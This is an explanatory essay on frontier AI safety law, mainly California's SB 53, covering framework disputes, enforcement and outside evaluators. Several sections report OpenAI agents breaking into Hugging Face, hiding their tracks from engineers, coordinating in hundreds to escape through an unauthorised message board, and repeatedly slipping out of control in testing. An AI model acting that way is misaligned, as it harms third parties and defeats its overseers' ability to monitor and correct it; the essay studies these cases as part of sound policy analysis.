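Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. A year earlier he had vetoed a bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener, that would have required safety tests of some models before release. SB 53's main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, according to the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) from AGORA, an archive of AI laws.

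Before 2026, a company that ignored its own framework faced little more than bad press. In California it now faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state attorney general can sue, so employees, customers and accident victims cannot enforce the framework.

SB 53 lists ten subjects that a company's framework must address, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the risks of using models inside the company, and the internal governance that ensures staff carry out the framework. The company only has to describe its approach to each subject. The law does not set the thresholds or specify who must approve a release.

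A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new text and its reasons. This requirement would not have stopped Anthropic from narrowing its rule on insiders eight days before it launched Claude Opus 4, and Anthropic could have waited until three weeks after the launch to explain the change.

The rules on disclosure are tighter. By the time a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. In 2025, Google published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after releasing the model, which it called experimental. That delay would probably break the law today, because a model counts as deployed once the company makes it available for others to use. Companies also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they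 follow their frameworks, unless the statement was made in good faith and reasonable at the time.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the reasoning behind the law. Companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check what they say. The report predicts that California will need stronger ways of evaluating companies.

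The legislature removed much of the outside checking from the bill before passing it. Under an earlier draft, outside auditors would have tested each year, from 2030, whether developers followed their own protocols, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The enacted law requires no audits. According to a later analysis by the California Legislature, amendments also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and let companies keep risk assessments of internal models out of public view. Companies now send confidential summaries of those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The attorney general has to learn of a breach from company disclosures, an employee or an accident.

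### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act also requires companies to publish safety frameworks and follow them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amendments removed a rule that would have barred companies from deploying models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if their own frameworks allowed it. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as the third state to enact a law of this kind.

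The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models. Developers can show that they meet these duties by following a code of practice published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

| | Legal position | Highest fine |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
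| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU, AI Act | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

No public report seems to record a fine against a frontier developer under any of these laws.

The European code assigns responsibilities in more detail than the American laws do. In its safety chapter, signatories agree to make the board in its supervisory role, or another independent body, responsible for overseeing the most serious risks, and to make executives responsible for managing them. Other staff support and monitor that work, and internal or external assessors check it. Signatories also agree to give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. Jan Leike's team at OpenAI had no such rule to cite when leaders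 turned down its requests for chips, although under the code the European Commission, not the team, could enforce one.

A signatory may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable under criteria it has set in advance. Much as in California, the company both writes the criteria and decides whether the model meets them. But the Commission can test a model itself and, if it has serious concerns, require the company to restrict or withdraw it. The Commission can therefore dispute a chief executive's judgment of the danger, whereas under SB 53 California's attorney general can ask only whether the company followed its rules and told the truth.

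### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

The first public accusation under SB 53 came five weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and rated it "High" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that a High rating meant OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

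OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the report published with the model (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI reads the wording as requiring the extra safeguards only when a model combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Based on proxy tests and the judgment of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), it had concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. OpenAI also admitted that it had no definitive way to measure it.

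Nathan Calvin of Encode found nothing ambiguous in the text. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that OpenAI should have clarified any doubtful rule before the launch. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which makes the Midas Project's case, Gallagher points out that OpenAI opens the model's safety report by saying it is activating the associated safeguards. Much later in the report, OpenAI concedes that they may not appear to meet the framework's standard.

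The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no official finding on the complaint has become public since.

If the case ever reached court, OpenAI could not win just by showing that it acted in good faith, because the law's good-faith exception covers misleading statements but not failure to follow a framework. The state would still have to prove what the framework required, while OpenAI, which wrote it, says it meant something else. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the side that drafted it, but no court has decided whether to treat a safety framework the same way. Until one does, a company can narrow a rule by reinterpreting it when it becomes inconvenient.

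Google had a similar dispute that month. Its framework commits it to run new evaluations when an update materially improves performance. On 12 February it updated Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which scored 84.6% on a hard reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first told the Midas Project that its evaluations of the older model applied, then that it had run additional ones. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher suspects that users had been running the new model all along, though Google had not said so.

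### Does overruling the reviewers break the law?

If OpenAI's chief executive released a model two months before the SAG thought its safeguards would be ready, that decision alone would not violate SB 53. The law punishes companies that fail to comply with their own frameworks, and OpenAI's framework lets leadership make all final decisions and accept residual risk.

California's SB 53 enforces whatever division of power a company has written down. If OpenAI had given its Safety Advisory Group a veto, a launch over the group's objection would be illegal in the state. This gives companies a reason not to write down a veto.

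The chief executive could still break the law by skipping steps, such as launching a High-rated model before staff had written a Safeguards Report. The rule on misleading statements is a bigger constraint. OpenAI has to address the safeguards when it publishes its reasons for the launch. If it calls them sufficient and leaves out that its own reviewers found them insufficient, the attorney general could argue that the statement is misleading. OpenAI would then have to show that the statement was reasonable as well as sincere, despite its reviewers' written finding. The state could also argue that the reviewers' conclusion is one of the assessment "results" that a company must summarise at launch. OpenAI doesn't promise to publish that conclusion, and SB 53 does not clearly require it to.

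A chief executive who was open about the disagreement would face much less legal risk. If the company published the reviewers' objection and the chief executive's reasons for rejecting it, SB 53 would probably require nothing more. The law makes it risky to hide an override, which may deter some overrides.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) requires the chief executive to get the Responsible Scaling Officer's agreement, so a release without it would break the RSP. It is less clear whether the release would also break the law, because Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53. SB 53 defines a framework by its content, as documented protocols to assess, manage and mitigate catastrophic risks, which fairly describes the RSP. Anthropic would answer that it had designated another document. The attorney general might have a stronger case under the rule on misleading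 statements, since a company that falsely says it follows the RSP has misled the public about how it manages catastrophic risk, whichever document it filed.

Staff have some protection even when nobody has broken a rule. Under SB 53, a company may not punish certain employees for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. This protection could cover a SAG member who reports an override that the framework permits. If the company then dismissed the member, the member would have to show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company would have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the member anyway. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October left open whether it would have acted anyway.

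SB 53's whistleblower protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports criticism that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. Contractors lost protection entirely. Other employees can still rely on California's general whistleblower law when they report violations, but an override by leadership is often not a violation. SB 53 also does not protect disclosures to journalists or to outside evaluators such as METR.

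Companies must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share its reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out anyone a report accuses. OpenAI's directors complained in 2023 that they had received wrong information, and the channel gives directors a source that does not go through the chief executive. But a launch two weeks away could happen before directors receive the next quarterly report.

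### Whether the laws reward vague promises

Gallagher argues that SB 53 has already led companies to promise less where their promises are legally binding. Anthropic endorsed the bill, then published its compliance framework just before the law took effect. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the RSP, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. The detailed commitments stayed in the RSP, which Anthropic treats as voluntary. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei defends this arrangement as necessary for flexibility.

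xAI's experience shows why a company's lawyers might prefer vague wording. As Gallagher reads it, the company's August 2025 framework ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%. The company said the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. This was before SB 53, but a company that did the same now would hand the attorney general an unusually simple case. xAI's rule was one of the few that an outsider could check with a single number.

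Gallagher also says that a $1 million fine does little to deter companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars. This weakens the argument, because a fine too small to make a company keep its promises should also be too small to make it rewrite them. Companies may instead fear other consequences, such as years of litigation, internal emails in court, or a judge's finding that they lied about safety. Those are harder to estimate and could easily outweigh the fine. The law also cannot explain everything companies have loosened. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment from the RSP, which it considered outside SB 53, and Karnofsky's reasons for the change were about rivals and distorted measurements.

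Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, argued that SB 53's prescribing so little may be a strength, because the technology moves too fast for officials to fix the best standards and technologists should lead. Gallagher accepts that officials shouldn't write the technical rules but objects to letting each company write its own. In American accounting, a nonprofit board of experts sets the standards under a federal regulator's supervision, and listed companies don't choose the rules for their own audits. Nobody has built a similar system for AI, but Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, have proposed one in which the government would define the outcomes it wants and license competing private bodies to work out how to reach them.

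### Hugging Face and the attorney general's suit

SB 53 did not cover the most serious known accident at an AI company, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The law requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but most of the definition requires death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe. The agents tried to hide their tracks from OpenAI's engineers. Even so, The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the break-in triggered none of the disclosure or enforcement rules. OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Wiener, who wrote the law, calls the omission a mistake.

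In August, in the last days of the legislative session, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. It wanted to count only conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and expose that organisation's confidential information. OpenAI had opposed Wiener's first bill and did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it.

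The office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of OpenAI. In late September it served the company with a subpoena (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, whose Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws.

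California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it monitored its models and tested them in secure environments, but failed to follow its own internal policies. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch. Bonta adds that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab," according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

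No court has ruled on these allegations. But the suit suggests that a safety document can bind a company through ordinary consumer law if its assurances are likely to deceive the public. Under the unfair competition law, the attorney general does not have to prove that any customer relied on the assurances or that the company knew they were untrue. The remedy could also be stronger than SB 53's, because Bonta is asking for an injunction as well as penalties, and a chief executive cannot overrule a court order. The suit also shows how hard a company can make it for the state to check its assurances. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

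LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that a coalition of online safety and consumer organisations sued five leading AI companies on 12 November to halt further development. The groups cannot enforce SB 53, because only the attorney general can seek penalties under it.

### What outside evaluators can see and say

For years, AI companies have let outsiders test their models on terms the companies set. In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR the finished GPT-5.6 Sol to evaluate, along with a version without its usual guardrails and the model's unedited reasoning. OpenAI also answered questions about its own safety claims. METR (2026) disclosed that it worked under a non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its account before publication, so OpenAI could have stopped METR from publishing any of what it saw.

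METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Carson (2026), who runs an advocacy group that wants binding rules, objects in *The people building the most powerful AI* that they did so at OpenAI's discretion, on its timetable and within a scope it chose. The findings were still embarrassing. The reports by OpenAI and the two outside groups described hundreds of agents working together to escape, and more than 70,000 messages and files exchanged on an unauthorised message board. A company that controls an investigation does not necessarily suppress its results, at least when the victim already knows about the accident.

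In September Amodei and Altman agreed to give independent evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. OpenAI said in October that it was close to signing contracts with its evaluators. Evaluators inside a company could watch training and internal testing, which tests of a finished model don't cover. The July break-in happened during that stage. How much this access constrains a chief executive depends on the contracts. If the company must approve what evaluators publish, as it did in June, they can warn managers but not the public. Neither chief executive offered them the power to stop a training run or a release.

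METR's review of Anthropic's risk report is the best example so far of an outsider publishing its disagreement. *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October 2026, examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing the wrong aims. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

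METR had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Without the review, outsiders could not have known that the missing passages made the company look worse. Anthropic could still keep its conclusion and continue selling its models. But if the low rating depends mainly on limited capabilities, the rating will need a new justification each time the models improve, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer will be approving reports whose methods a respected evaluator has publicly called inadequate.

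### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that the commitments are voluntary and that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (October 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono discussed a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" released by the White House and leading companies. He welcomed it as a path towards self-regulation but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

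The government has since set deadlines. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so auditors who start before then will have little to measure a company against except its own documents. An auditor who checks OpenAI's release decisions against its framework would have to pass an override by leadership, because the framework allows one.

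Each company would also decide how strong to make the safety team that the accord requires. The January standards could define what counts as a safety team, which is the point in dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team, and could require auditors to report directly to the board. But a company that ignored the standards would be breaking a promise to the president, and would be breaking the law only if a regulator could show that it had misled the public about keeping that promise.

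### Stopping a model, and Anthropic's draft bill

In June 2026, a US government order forced Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, though it formally barred only foreign nationals from using them. Neither the RSP nor SB 53 played any part. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, calls the method terrible and ad hoc, and thinks it permanently damaged America's relations with its allies and trust in its technology. He would prefer a formal power that a company could quickly challenge in court.

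In October, a version of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had drafted and shared with a few congressional offices reached the press. Under the draft, the Department of Commerce could rely on an independent evaluator's assessment to ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended this as a balance between letting courts act quickly in an emergency and making them apply a meaningful standard, because officials could abuse the power to halt a model. He conceded that the standard must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power.

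Critics thought it was that high. Mowshowitz wants officials to be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI could not be undone. He adds that the company would choose the evaluator, who would probably be the government's only source of information inside the laboratory. An evaluator who depends on a company for its next contract has a reason not to supply evidence that would block the company's model. Cimino's worry about abuse is serious after June, when Anthropic lost two products over what it considered a few minor flaws, but it is also convenient for a company that would be the target of such orders.

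The draft's threshold for danger came from California law, which defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face break-in fell far below that. Mowshowitz says the threshold was always a compromise and that the accident has strengthened the case for lowering it. Cimino agreed that it was probably time to revisit it.

The sharpest dispute was over state law. Anthropic says Congress should override state rules on AI safety only in return for a very strong national standard. Cimino said the draft left states free to legislate on whistleblowers, child protection and liability. Calvin thought the draft would override significant parts of state law, and that its wording seemed meant to prevent states from blocking dangerous deployments. Mowshowitz was not sure that passing the bill would be better than passing nothing. Cimino promised to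 revise the language so that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its models.

Cimino favoured common federal rules on disclosing tests and reporting incidents, two subjects that make up a large part of California's SB 53. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so the wording of the override clause in a federal bill would decide whether California's attorney general could still sue a company for breaking its own framework.
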